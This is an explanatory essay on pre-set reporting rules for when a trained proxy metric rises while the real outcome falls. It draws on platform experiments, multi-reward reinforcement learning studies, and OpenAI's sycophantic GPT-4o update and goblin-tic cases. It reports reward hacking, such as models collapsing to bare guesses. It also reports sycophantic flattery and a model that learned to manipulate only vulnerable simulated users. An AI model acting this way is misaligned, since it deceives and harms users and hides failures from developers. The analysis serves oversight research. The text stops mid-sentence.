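# Defining divergence triggers for general-purpose AI models that have no single optimised metric

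## What is a divergence trigger, and what does it need?

A divergence trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, that requires someone to file a report when the measure a system was built to improve (the proxy) rises while the result it stands for (the outcome) worsens by more than a set amount. Such rules matter for artificial intelligence because developers train AI systems to raise numerical scores, which nearly always stand in for something harder to measure. No known law contains a divergence trigger. The closest published proposals concern social media feeds, where a company relies on a few main metrics. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a harder case because its developer combines many scores in training and people use it for everything from homework to medical questions. Most of the evidence on how proxies and outcomes diverge comes from the simpler systems.

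Bing, Microsoft's search engine, supplies an everyday example. Microsoft's executives had two long-term goals for it: a larger share of all searches, and more revenue per search. During one experiment a bug gave users very poor results. As Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, report, distinct queries per user then rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. People who had not found what they wanted searched again, and the advertisements looked better next to bad results. Kohavi and colleagues explain the puzzle by splitting the query count into its factors:

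queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. Sessions per user go up when satisfied people come back, while queries per session often go up when people are struggling. The total number of queries depends on both, so a rise can be good or bad. Bing made sessions per user a key part of how it judged experiments.

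Any process that chose changes by queries and revenue alone would have kept the Microsoft bug. When a training process makes this kind of choice, researchers call the result reward hacking, meaning behaviour that raises the proxy while lowering what the proxy should measure. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the common cases, in which user ratings stand in for helpful conversation and passing unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) stands in for working code. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal definition. Let r\* be the true value of an answer and r̃ the score that training gives it. Reward hacking occurs when training moves a model towards answers with a high r̃ and a worse r\*. Early in training the two tend to rise together. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards unusual answers, unlike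 those the scorer usually handles, for which a high score no longer indicates quality. A proxy that passed a check at the start can therefore fail later, which is a reason to keep checking. Rogero also finds no fix that keeps working as models grow more capable, so checking remains necessary.

Ordinary incident reporting would miss most of this, because it starts from an event that somebody notices, such as an outage, a data breach or an injury. Wang and colleagues write that reward hacking in large models "rarely looks like total task collapse". Bing's servers kept running through the bug, and the two figures that executives watched improved. In such a case, many people each lose a little, and none of them can see what the other version would have given them, so the loss is visible only when someone compares groups that used different versions.

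### The rule and its five needs

Write ΔP for the difference in the proxy between users who have the new version and similar users who do not, and ΔY for the same difference in the outcome. The rule is then:

report if ΔP > 0 and ΔY < −d, each with a stated confidence

Here d is the smallest decline worth reporting. This formula is an analytical construction, not taken from any statute or standard. Its confidence requirement can determine whether a company must report. Suppose d is 1%, and an experiment estimates that the outcome fell by 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5% to 2.5%. The rule does not require a report, since the true fall may be smaller than 1%. It would require one if a larger experiment narrowed the interval to between 1.2% and 1.8%. So a company that tests on few users will seldom have to report anything. A regulator could instead require a report whenever the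 data cannot rule out a fall of d, which would encourage large samples but produce many more reports.

For the rule to operate, somebody has to name a proxy and an outcome, keep a comparison group, set the threshold d, and make a particular person or body responsible for reporting. None of these is trivial, even for a single feed. The proxy, for example, can be chosen at several levels. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels at which a platform can be said to maximise something: the company's overall goals, such as daily active users; a team's goals for the next 6 to 12 months; the metrics a proposed feature has to move in a test of a week or two; and the predictions in the ranking formula, such as the probability of a click. Whoever defines the trigger has to state which level they mean.

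If the outcome is broad, it may never move enough to register. Cunningham and colleagues found that changes to ranking typically shift well-being or political polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between those who had a large change to its feed and those who had gone six months without it. This is weak evidence that the change was harmless, because comparing individual users would not reveal effects on publishers or on society at large. But it suggests that a trigger tied to "well-being" would rarely fire, whatever was happening. Narrower outcomes are easier to move. One platform reported that it could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, though it could hardly change well-being.

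Averages can also obscure large changes in small groups. A 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. *PROXIMA* (2026), a method for auditing a proxy already in use, scores the proxy's reliability and identifies the user groups for which it fails. The same approach could show which groups need separate outcomes in a trigger.

The usual comparison group is a holdout, a randomly chosen set of users whom the company leaves on the older version. Random selection makes the two groups alike in everything except the change, so holidays, news and competitors affect both equally. Holdouts also measure the combined effect of many small changes, which is useful because a platform may change its algorithms dozens or hundreds of times a year. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) notes that many platforms already keep holdouts and that most of these are undisclosed.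 It proposes requiring platforms to run holdouts for at least 12 months, publish the aggregate results and submit to an independent audit. The audit guards against a company neglecting the old version, for instance by no longer retraining the models behind it, which would make the holdout's experience artificially poor and the company's changes look good.

Lawmakers in at least one state have taken up the idea. The Illinois General Assembly's *Better Social Media Feeds Act* (2026), a bill Senator Sue Rezin introduced in February, would require 12-month holdouts, yearly disclosure and a yearly audit.

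### Facebook's minimum integrity holdout

Facebook has run the clearest real test of the single-metric case. Its feed ranks posts largely by how likely each user is to engage with them, but the ranking formula also includes "quality terms", which push down material such as clickbait and links to pages built to carry advertising. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of these terms. After one month, those users were more active by most measures and were shown around 0.4% more items. After two years, they were less active than other users.

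Under the rule, the change being tested is the removal of quality terms, the proxy is activity in the first weeks, and the outcome is long-run activity. The usual groups are reversed, since the small random group received the change and everyone else served as the baseline. An ordinary launch test of a week or two would probably have counted the removal as a modest success. A divergence trigger would not have fired at one month either, because nobody yet knew the outcome. It could have fired only after the decline appeared, sometime between the first month and the end of the second year.

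Whether the trigger would have fired depends on d, and the public record has too little detail to settle it. The one-month figure comes from a leaked internal document and the two-year result from Jeff Horwitz's 2023 book about the company. Cunningham and colleagues give no size for the later fall. This case was also easier than others will be, because lost activity costs Facebook money, so the company had its own reason to look for it. It would have had less reason to look for users who slept worse or believed more false things but kept using the site.

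The table compares Facebook's test with the two proposals. Neither proposal includes a threshold, so both would make the figures public and leave readers to decide when a decline is serious.

| Need | Facebook's test | Moehring and colleagues | Illinois General Assembly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Short-run activity, such as impressions | Ranking weights and the metrics used to judge product teams, both disclosed | The same, with weights grouped into quartiles |
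| Outcome | Activity after two years | Retention, user surveys and measures of harm or benefit | "Long-term user value" metrics that the platform chooses |
| Comparison group | Random users with fewer quality terms | Users frozen on the old design for 12 months or more | Users exempt from design changes for 12 months or more |
| Threshold | None published | None | None |
| Duty to report | None; the early results leaked | Public results and an outside audit | Yearly public disclosure and an outside audit |

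### Surrogates, and how often the sign reverses

Two years is a long time to wait for a trigger to fire. The standard remedy is a surrogate, a short-run measure that predicts the long-run outcome. A surrogate predicts correctly when a change's entire long-run effect passes through it, a condition the statistician Ross Prentice set out in 1989 for medical trials. Facebook's case shows how the condition can fail. Early activity did not capture whatever drove users away over two years, and it predicted the wrong direction of change.

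The largest public check of a surrogate comes from Netflix. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, studied 1,098 test arms from 200 experiments on the company's personalisation algorithms. (An A/B test assigns users at random to different versions of a product, and each new version is an arm.) For each arm, they fitted a linear formula that predicts a user's average daily outcome over 63 days from the first 14 days of the same measure. Launch decisions based on this prediction would have matched decisions based on the full 63 days of data in about 95% of cases.

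That figure somewhat overstates the surrogate's performance. About 79% of the two-month readings showed no statistically significant effect, so a manager who never launched anything would have matched at least that often. The first 14 days are also part of the 63-day average they are used to predict. The results for launches are more informative. The two-month reading supported 79% of the launches that the two-week prediction supported, and the prediction identified only 65% of the launches that the two-month reading supported. The most useful result for a divergence trigger is that the two-week reading never supported launching a change that was significantly harmful at 63 days, so a trigger that compared those two readings would never have fired. The finding covers one company, one kind of change and two months, whereas Facebook's decline is on record only at two years.

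*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Participants largely shared the impression that short-run and long-run effects seldom have opposite signs, and that published accounts overstate the problem because reversals make better stories. Kohavi and colleagues, quoted in the paper, could not find a single Microsoft experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the other direction.

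The workshop named three situations in which reversals are more likely: changes to content quality or relevance, aggressive monetisation in games, which lifts revenue until players leave, and pricing tests distorted by how far ahead customers book. Facebook's holdout is an example of the first, as are several cases that ran in the opposite direction. When YouTube pushed down "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks but higher than the holdout group's after three months. When Facebook sent only relevant notifications, time spent fell at first but was higher than in the comparison group after a year. No trigger would fire in these two cases, because the outcome improved, but they show how a team that judges by the short-run figure can reject a good change.

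It is less clear how far to rely on the workshop's main finding. Sigerson and colleagues themselves say that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies stop obviously bad experiments early and reserve long ones for important changes, so the long-run record contains more successes than failures. Much of the evidence, including Netflix's, also compares a measure with a later reading of the same measure, whereas a divergence trigger will often compare two different measures. Conflict looks more common in that case. Many of the platform staff who met with Cunningham and colleagues had found that posts with higher predicted engagement scored worse on quality, particularly in politics and health.

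Effects that keep their sign can still change size. At Pandora, a music service, the effect of heavier advertising after one year could be more than double the effect at two months. If d is 1%, a decline of 0.6% at two months would not require a report, but it could grow to 1.2% by twelve months, which would. A surrogate can also stop working once people optimise for it. One workshop participant described a team that finds a link between use on day 7 and use on day 60, then sends a notification every seven days. Use on day 7 rises but no longer predicts use on day 60. Once a developer trains on a surrogate, it becomes another proxy, and a trigger can no longer use it as the outcome. The workshop concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, even for a company that can do only a few, because without some of them nobody can tell whether a surrogate works.

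Large platforms run 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, typically for between three days and three months, and cannot hold out users for years on each one. If reversals are rare and cluster as the workshop described, most genuine alarms should come from a few known kinds of change. Those changes should get long holdouts first, and an alarm from any other kind should prompt an early check for chance or faulty measurement. It is an open question which changes to a language model are prone to reversals. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that chatbots may have a similar problem, but the reversals they document come from feeds, search, notifications and bookings. The nearest counterpart to a change in content quality is probably a change in what training rewards as a good answer, which developers usually make by adjusting a mixture of scores.

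## Why is there no single score or outcome to compare?

Developers set this mixture of scores after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company next trains the model to imitate ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, OpenAI rates them with a range of reward signals, and training makes the higher-rated answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written standard of behaviour, and whether users like it. OpenAI says the choice of signals and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

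*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) sorts the sources of these signals into three kinds. Human feedback usually reaches the model through a reward model, which predicts the answers people would prefer. Verifiable rewards come from automatic checks, such as comparing a maths answer with the known solution. Rubrics list separate criteria for an open-ended answer, and another language model marks the answer on each one. Developers may also add reward terms for style or length. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, a judge model marks each report from 0 to 4 on every criterion. The reward combines the weighted average of those marks with smaller rewards for format, citations and use of search.

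Training needs one number per answer, so developers have to combine the signals. The simplest method is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Another method is a constraint, which requires one score to reach a set level while training raises the rest. A third is normalisation, which rescales each signal to a common spread before adding them, so that a signal with large numbers does not dominate the total.

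Training software often rescales the total reward before using it to update the model. Under group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method, it groups the answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can remove information about how much better one answer is than another. If two answers have totals of 0 and 1, their adjusted scores are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, because the better answer satisfied two rewards instead of one, the adjusted scores are the same.

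### Could the aggregate reward be the proxy?

The aggregate reward works poorly as a proxy, even though it is a single number that developers log throughout training. Because training is meant to raise it, the trigger's first condition, a rise in the proxy, would hold for almost every new version. The trigger would then depend on the outcome alone, and when it did fire, the total would not show which signal was at fault.

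The score also has no fixed meaning. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes five training runs with different rewards and penalties. In the tool-use run, an answer earns the share of required criteria that it meets, but an unrequested side effect reduces its reward to zero or below. In another run, a failed answer can lose up to 0.25 for excessive length, and the developers added a further length term late in training. A score of 0.6 would therefore mean different things in these two runs, and its meaning in the second changed when the developers added that term.

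Logged rewards can also fail to reflect what a model has learned. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026), the software scored attempts in groups of 16 and replaced every group whose attempts all earned the same reward. The log therefore covered only cases where attempts earned different rewards. Each run's average logged reward was between 0.50 and 0.54, and the researchers had to rely on separate evaluations to measure learning.

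Some recent models have no aggregate reward in their last stage of training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) went through three rounds of reinforcement learning, first on many automatically checked tasks, then on software engineering, then on human feedback. For its successor, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA kept one round over all the tasks but found that, as the number of tasks grew, each batch had too few examples from each domain. It therefore trained more than ten specialist models, each with its own training pipeline, and had the main model learn from them. The main model writes an answer, the specialist for that domain supplies its own probabilities for each next word, and training moves the main model's probabilities towards them. DeepSeek replaced its mixed reinforcement learning stage entirely with this method in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

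That last stage improves the model's resemblance to the specialists. Resemblance would be a poor proxy, because it rises just as readily when a specialist has learned to game its own reward. A trigger could use the specialists' rewards instead, but that would mean tracking ten or more proxies.

### When the total rises and correctness falls

Even when a total score is calculated the same way each time, it can rise while a model gets worse at its main task. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen even if every reward measures something worthwhile, because the developer may combine the rewards badly.

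Their mathematical model has one prompt and two yes-or-no rewards. The primary reward is for the main task, such as a correct answer, and the auxiliary reward is for a desirable extra, such as a short one. The AI model has three options:

- It can do nothing useful and earn neither reward.
- It can take a shortcut, which always earns the auxiliary reward and earns the primary reward with probability η.
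- It can make an honest attempt, which earns the auxiliary reward with probability η and the primary reward with probability η + (1 − η)ρ.

The compatibility of the two rewards, η, is the chance that one answer satisfies both. The primary success rate, ρ, is the chance that an honest attempt earns the primary reward when it does not earn both, and it is low when the task is hard.

Suppose compatibility is 0.1 and the primary success rate is 0.9. The shortcut is always short and is correct 10% of the time, so it scores 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 on average. The honest attempt is short 10% of the time and correct with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91, so it scores 0.1 + 0.91 = 1.01. Training on the sum therefore favours the shortcut, even though it is correct much less often. In general, the shortcut leads by (1 − η)(1 − ρ), where η and ρ are compatibility and the primary success rate, so it scores higher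 unless one of them equals 1.

Li and colleagues prove a theorem about every symmetric rule for combining the two rewards. A rule is symmetric if swapping the rewards leaves the total unchanged, so an answer that is only correct earns as much as one that is only short. The theorem also requires the rule to give more for one reward than for none, and at least as much for both as for one. If η and ρ are below 1, GRPO then drives the probability of the shortcut to 1, wherever the model starts. In one calculation with the values above, the model starts by choosing the honest attempt 45% of the time and the shortcut 5%. The honest attempt becomes more likely at first and the shortcut takes over later, so an early check would have found improvement.

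The proof follows the average update for a model with three options, whereas real training makes random updates and a real model has far more options. The proof also describes what happens in the limit, which may take many steps to approach. In one example, the shortcut needs about a million steps to reach 99%. The theorem does not cover unequal weights or a method that normalises each reward separately.

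Whether the takeover counts as reward hacking depends on what the developer wants. Suppose the true value of an answer is a weighted sum of correctness and brevity. The shortcut is worse only if ρ times the weight on correctness exceeds the weight on brevity. If ρ is 0.9, a developer who values brevity 95% as much as correctness gets a good result from the takeover, while one who values it a tenth as much gets reward hacking. Both developers would see identical training logs, so no trigger can detect a divergence from the logs alone unless someone first specifies the outcome.

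Li and colleagues then tested the idea on language models. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words). The table gives pass@4, the share of problems for which at least one of four attempts is correct.

| Training reward | pass@4 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.076 | 497 |
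| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 |
| Sum of the two | 0.220 | 9 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 |
| Constraint | 0.222 | 9 |
| Each reward normalised | 0.217 | 9 |
| Li and colleagues' gated rule | 0.581 | 175 |

After training with any of the four usual methods, the model gave bare guesses. The summed version still beat the starting model, 0.220 to 0.076. A trigger that compared the new version with the old would not have fired, because both measures had improved. The loss shows up only in a comparison with a model trained on correctness alone, which a company might never build. The damage was plainer with a different auxiliary reward. When Li and colleagues rewarded negative final answers, which are right for about 5% of the problems, the summed version gave a negative answer essentially every time and its pass@4 fell to 0.041.

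A weight of 0.9 on correctness did not help, even though it gives the honest attempt 0.829 and the shortcut only 0.19 in the worked example. On hard problems, GRPO's rescaling can remove the effect of the weights. Suppose none of eight answers is correct and four are short. Their rewards are 0.1 and 0, which become +1 and −1 after rescaling, just as they would if brevity had a weight of 0.9. A weight that works for one model also may not work for another. In the test with negative answers, the same weights protected Qwen3-4B, with a pass@4 of 0.616, but not the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which scored 0.040.

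The gated rule rewards brevity only when the answer is correct. In these experiments, a correct short answer earned 1, a correct long answer 0.5 and a wrong answer 0. Under this rule, the shortcut in the worked example would earn 0.1 and the honest attempt 0.505. To decide which reward should act as the gate, Li and colleagues train briefly on each one alone and choose the one that changes the model least, since learning a shortcut tends to change the model a lot. This method picked correctness in every test. But they assume that one reward deserves priority, and they leave cases with several such rewards, or none, to future work. General-purpose assistants often face such cases, because correctness has no obvious priority when someone asks for a poem or for comfort.

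Liu and colleagues earlier found that normalising each reward separately improved training, but a closely related method failed in Li and colleagues' tests. Both teams report that models often optimise the easiest reward whatever its weight, and both suggest giving that reward only once the harder one has reached a threshold.

A total score can rise during training while performance on the main task falls. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave equal weight to accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. On three maths benchmarks, the average of the three criteria rose from 46 before training to 75 after it, while accuracy fell from 56 to 38.

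Choosing by the average would also have picked the wrong method among those Yuan and colleagues compared. The method with the highest average, 81, had an accuracy of 51, lower than before training. Their own method, which keeps shifting weight towards rewards that lag or stall, reached an accuracy of 61 with an average of only 67. With a weaker starting model, however, equal weights raised accuracy from 8 to 16.

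The other account is *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026). Verma trained a small model to answer questions by searching, with a five-part reward that added points for correctness and for answers grounded in the retrieved text, and subtracted points for the number of searches, repeated queries and malformed commands. Verma writes that reward and accuracy diverged at about step 1302, but the accompanying figures suggest they diverged earlier. Accuracy on held-out questions had already dropped from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9% at step 1000, while the training score had climbed to about 0.50. The run collapsed outright at step 1302, so a trigger tied to held-out accuracy could have given about 300 steps' warning.

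Verma first suspected that a limit on answer length was causing the collapse and doubled the limit, but the collapse returned at step 1416. Verma solved the problem by rewarding good search behaviour only in proportion to correctness. Verma warns that this remedy needs a model that is right some of the time, because otherwise the model gets no reward for searching well and has nothing to learn from.

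*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) seems to show the opposite. NVIDIA found that training on maths, coding, chat and other tasks all at once was less prone to reward hacking than training on them in stages. Both findings can hold, probably because mixing tasks is different from adding several rewards to the same answer. If a maths problem has only a correctness reward, a wrong answer cannot make up the lost reward by being short.

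Extra training can also raise a score without making the outcome worse, in which case a divergence trigger would not fire. In *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), further reinforcement learning kept improving the model's coverage of each task but no longer raised its official benchmark score, which counts only results above a threshold.

### Whose outcome should count?

Choosing a proxy would still not settle which outcome to compare, because people use the same assistant for different purposes. A programmer wants code that works, while someone asking about a symptom needs to know whether to see a doctor. Two students may ask the same homework question, one to finish quickly and the other to understand the subject, and the best answer for one may be poor for the other.

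An average over all these uses would not settle the matter. Suppose a new version makes 2% of use 10% worse and the other 98% of use 1% better. The average change is

0.98 × 1% − 0.02 × 10% = +0.78%

and no trigger based on the average would fire. The loss in the small group would have to exceed 49% before the average fell at all. The result also depends on how much each kind of use counts. If the 2% were medical questions and a regulator gave each loss there five times the weight, the total would become 0.98% − 1.00%, a slight decline. No experiment can supply that weight, because it is a judgement about which harms matter more.

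Training can also produce such losses systematically. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained a model on feedback from simulated users of a therapy-style chat, some of whom would reward harmful answers. Even when only 2% of users would do so, the model learned to recognise them from the conversation and act harmfully only with them. Breaking down the results by age or country might not reveal such a group, because its members differ from other users in how they respond to the assistant.

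One possible response is to give up on a common standard. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for training models on what each person prefers. That would remove some of the averaging from training but make the outcome harder to measure. The paper warns that a personalised system could gradually shift what its users want in commercially or politically valuable directions. A measure of how well the assistant satisfies people's preferences could then improve because the preferences had changed.

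### Could one broad measure serve?

An economist might reply that user retention, or the amount people are willing to pay, covers programming, homework and health advice in one figure, without anyone having to list the uses. On this view, people know what they wanted from an assistant, find out over the following months whether they got it, and stay or leave accordingly. Bing's sessions per user and Facebook's two-year activity figures are precedents.

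OpenAI's experience is evidence against the quick versions of such a measure. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, within days because the update flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. In small tests before the launch, the update had done better on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These measures were broad, but OpenAI does not list retention or willingness to pay among them. A test of several months might have produced a different result.

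Waiting longer would not help with harms that users never trace back to the assistant. Someone who receives false reassurance about a symptom may not connect it with a later illness, and someone who enjoys flattery may keep paying for it. Other harms fall on people who are not users, such as the customers of a business that runs faulty AI-written code. Willingness to pay also gives more weight to people with more money, and when an employer buys the subscription, it may reflect the employer's interests more than those of the staff who use the assistant.

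A broad measure also changes little when a small group is harmed, even if the people harmed notice. If 1% of users receive bad health advice and a tenth of them leave, retention falls by only 0.1 percentage points. A threshold of one percentage point would miss this drop, and a threshold low enough to catch it would require a very large experiment and would also flag many harmless changes.

A clear fall in long-run retention relative to a holdout group would still justify a report, because it could reveal a loss that many users feel but nobody thought to measure. Some falls would be harmless, such as when a student cancels after learning the subject. But steady or rising retention would be weak evidence that a particular use, such as health advice or teaching, had not got worse. A broad measure like retention can therefore supplement narrower outcomes but cannot replace them.

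## What did two failures of mixed rewards at OpenAI look like?

OpenAI has described two cases in which changes to its mixture of rewards altered ChatGPT in unintended ways. The GPT-4o update that the company withdrew in April 2025 was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users even when this made it less helpful. From late 2025, a series of models kept mentioning goblins. The sycophancy was much more serious, but the record of the goblin case shows more clearly how one reward signal can affect every use of a model.

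### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each one, the company tested many small training changes separately, combined them into a single model and evaluated the result. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have made the model sycophantic.

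One change was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably added to the problem, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment and did not say what the primary signal measured or how much weight any signal had.

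*Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) explains why ratings of this kind are easy to exploit. Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the ratings. Most reward models learn from pairs of answers in which someone has picked the better one, but a thumbs-up concerns only one answer. Few people click the buttons, and although frustration explains a thumbs-down, Lambert wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up. The person rating the answer also wrote the question, which John Schulman, an AI researcher whom Lambert quotes, thinks is probably the cause of sycophancy. For example, someone who asks whether a business idea is any good may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that says yes.

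OpenAI reviewed the update in four ways before launch. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide. The update did well in A/B tests, but some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off.

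The fullest account from outside the company is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. In A/B tests, users preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily, so even a short-run measure of retention favoured the wrong version. Daily and weekly return rates had by then become an important measure at OpenAI.

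The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found that HH prolonged conversations too readily and validated users too much. Three employees told the reporters that the team had opened an internal channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI launched the update because the people who tried it had liked it.

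Neither the offline tests nor the A/B tests measured sycophancy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI also wasn't searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. But it did have some means of studying such outcomes. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month of daily use. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This correlation does not show that heavy use caused the problems, since unhappy people may use a chatbot more, but it was a reason to doubt that more use meant better results.

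The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided the model was not acceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the short explanation OpenAI published first.

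OpenAI described the restored version, from late March, as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. This shows a weakness in any trigger that compares each version only with the previous one. If the threshold d is 1% and three updates in a row each make the outcome 0.8% worse, none of them requires a report, although the total decline is about 2.4%. Also comparing each version with a fixed older one would catch this decline.

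The harm done by the April update is hard to measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases span several months and more than one version, so they don't show the effect of an update that lasted about three and a half days. After August 2025 OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Without the same estimate for HH and its predecessor, nobody can tell whether the update made such signs more common. Lambert raises the possibility that the update was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, average performance across all uses could have improved.

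The conflict between use and well-being continued after the update. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was less validating, and a team that included Stanford psychiatrists found it better at detecting mental health problems. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and an internal memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A divergence trigger would not have fired for GPT-5, because the outcome had improved, but the usage figures gave the company a reason to undo some of that improvement.

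### The goblin habit, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI first clearly measured the goblin habit in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. According to its *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company was checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming. It has published no base rate, and such a rise can be hard to notice if the word is rare. For example, a word that had appeared in one of every 10,000 answers would, after a 175% rise, appear in fewer than three.

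The habit was easier to notice in GPT-5.4, in early 2026. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a user called pants2 complained of seeing the word in almost every conversation. OpenAI investigated again and found the mentions concentrated among people who had chosen "Nerdy", a ChatGPT personality. In its system prompt, OpenAI told the model to be a playful, wise mentor and to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word came up about 78 times as often per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

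To find the cause, the researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. OpenAI does not report how much higher the scores were, but even a small advantage can shape a model if it recurs over many training steps.

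That reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, so it could not by itself explain why goblins turned up in other conversations. OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins during training, with and without the prompt. They rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, though from different starting levels. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to answers given without the prompt.

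OpenAI also identified a way the habit could reinforce itself. The reward encouraged playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, and the model then produced more answers like these. OpenAI reused some of the model's answers as examples in later supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns by imitation, so a new model could pick up the habit without receiving the Nerdy reward. When researchers searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, they found many examples with goblins and gremlins. They also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

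OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. Creature mentions by GPT-5.4's reasoning version fell. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI's employees noticed this as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added an instruction telling it never to mention goblins, pigeons or other animals unless they were clearly relevant (Willison, 2026). The software developer Simon Willison posted the instruction on 28 April, and OpenAI published its explanation the following day.

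No headline metric had moved in the goblin case, which OpenAI contrasts with faults that show up as a failing evaluation or a jump in a training metric. In the GPT-4o case, ratings and return rates rose while behaviour worsened, so a trigger needed only a measure of sycophancy to compare them with. With the goblins, even a check on the responsible reward could have missed the unwanted effect on everyone else if it covered only Nerdy users, whom the reward was meant to serve. Those users had asked for playful language and may have enjoyed the creatures.

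### How far a rewarded habit spreads

References to goblins could have spread beyond the Nerdy prompt through two processes, and OpenAI's figures do not separate them. One is the reuse of old answers as training examples. The other, more direct process is that training the model under one prompt can change its behaviour under the rest, because the same model answers under every prompt.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested the direct process on Qwen3-4B and another small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned 120 versions, covering four behaviours and 15 system prompts for each model, then tested every version under the other prompts. One of the behaviours was mentioning goblins, which the models learned from example answers, without a reward. The researchers measured how closely a behaviour stayed with its training prompt:

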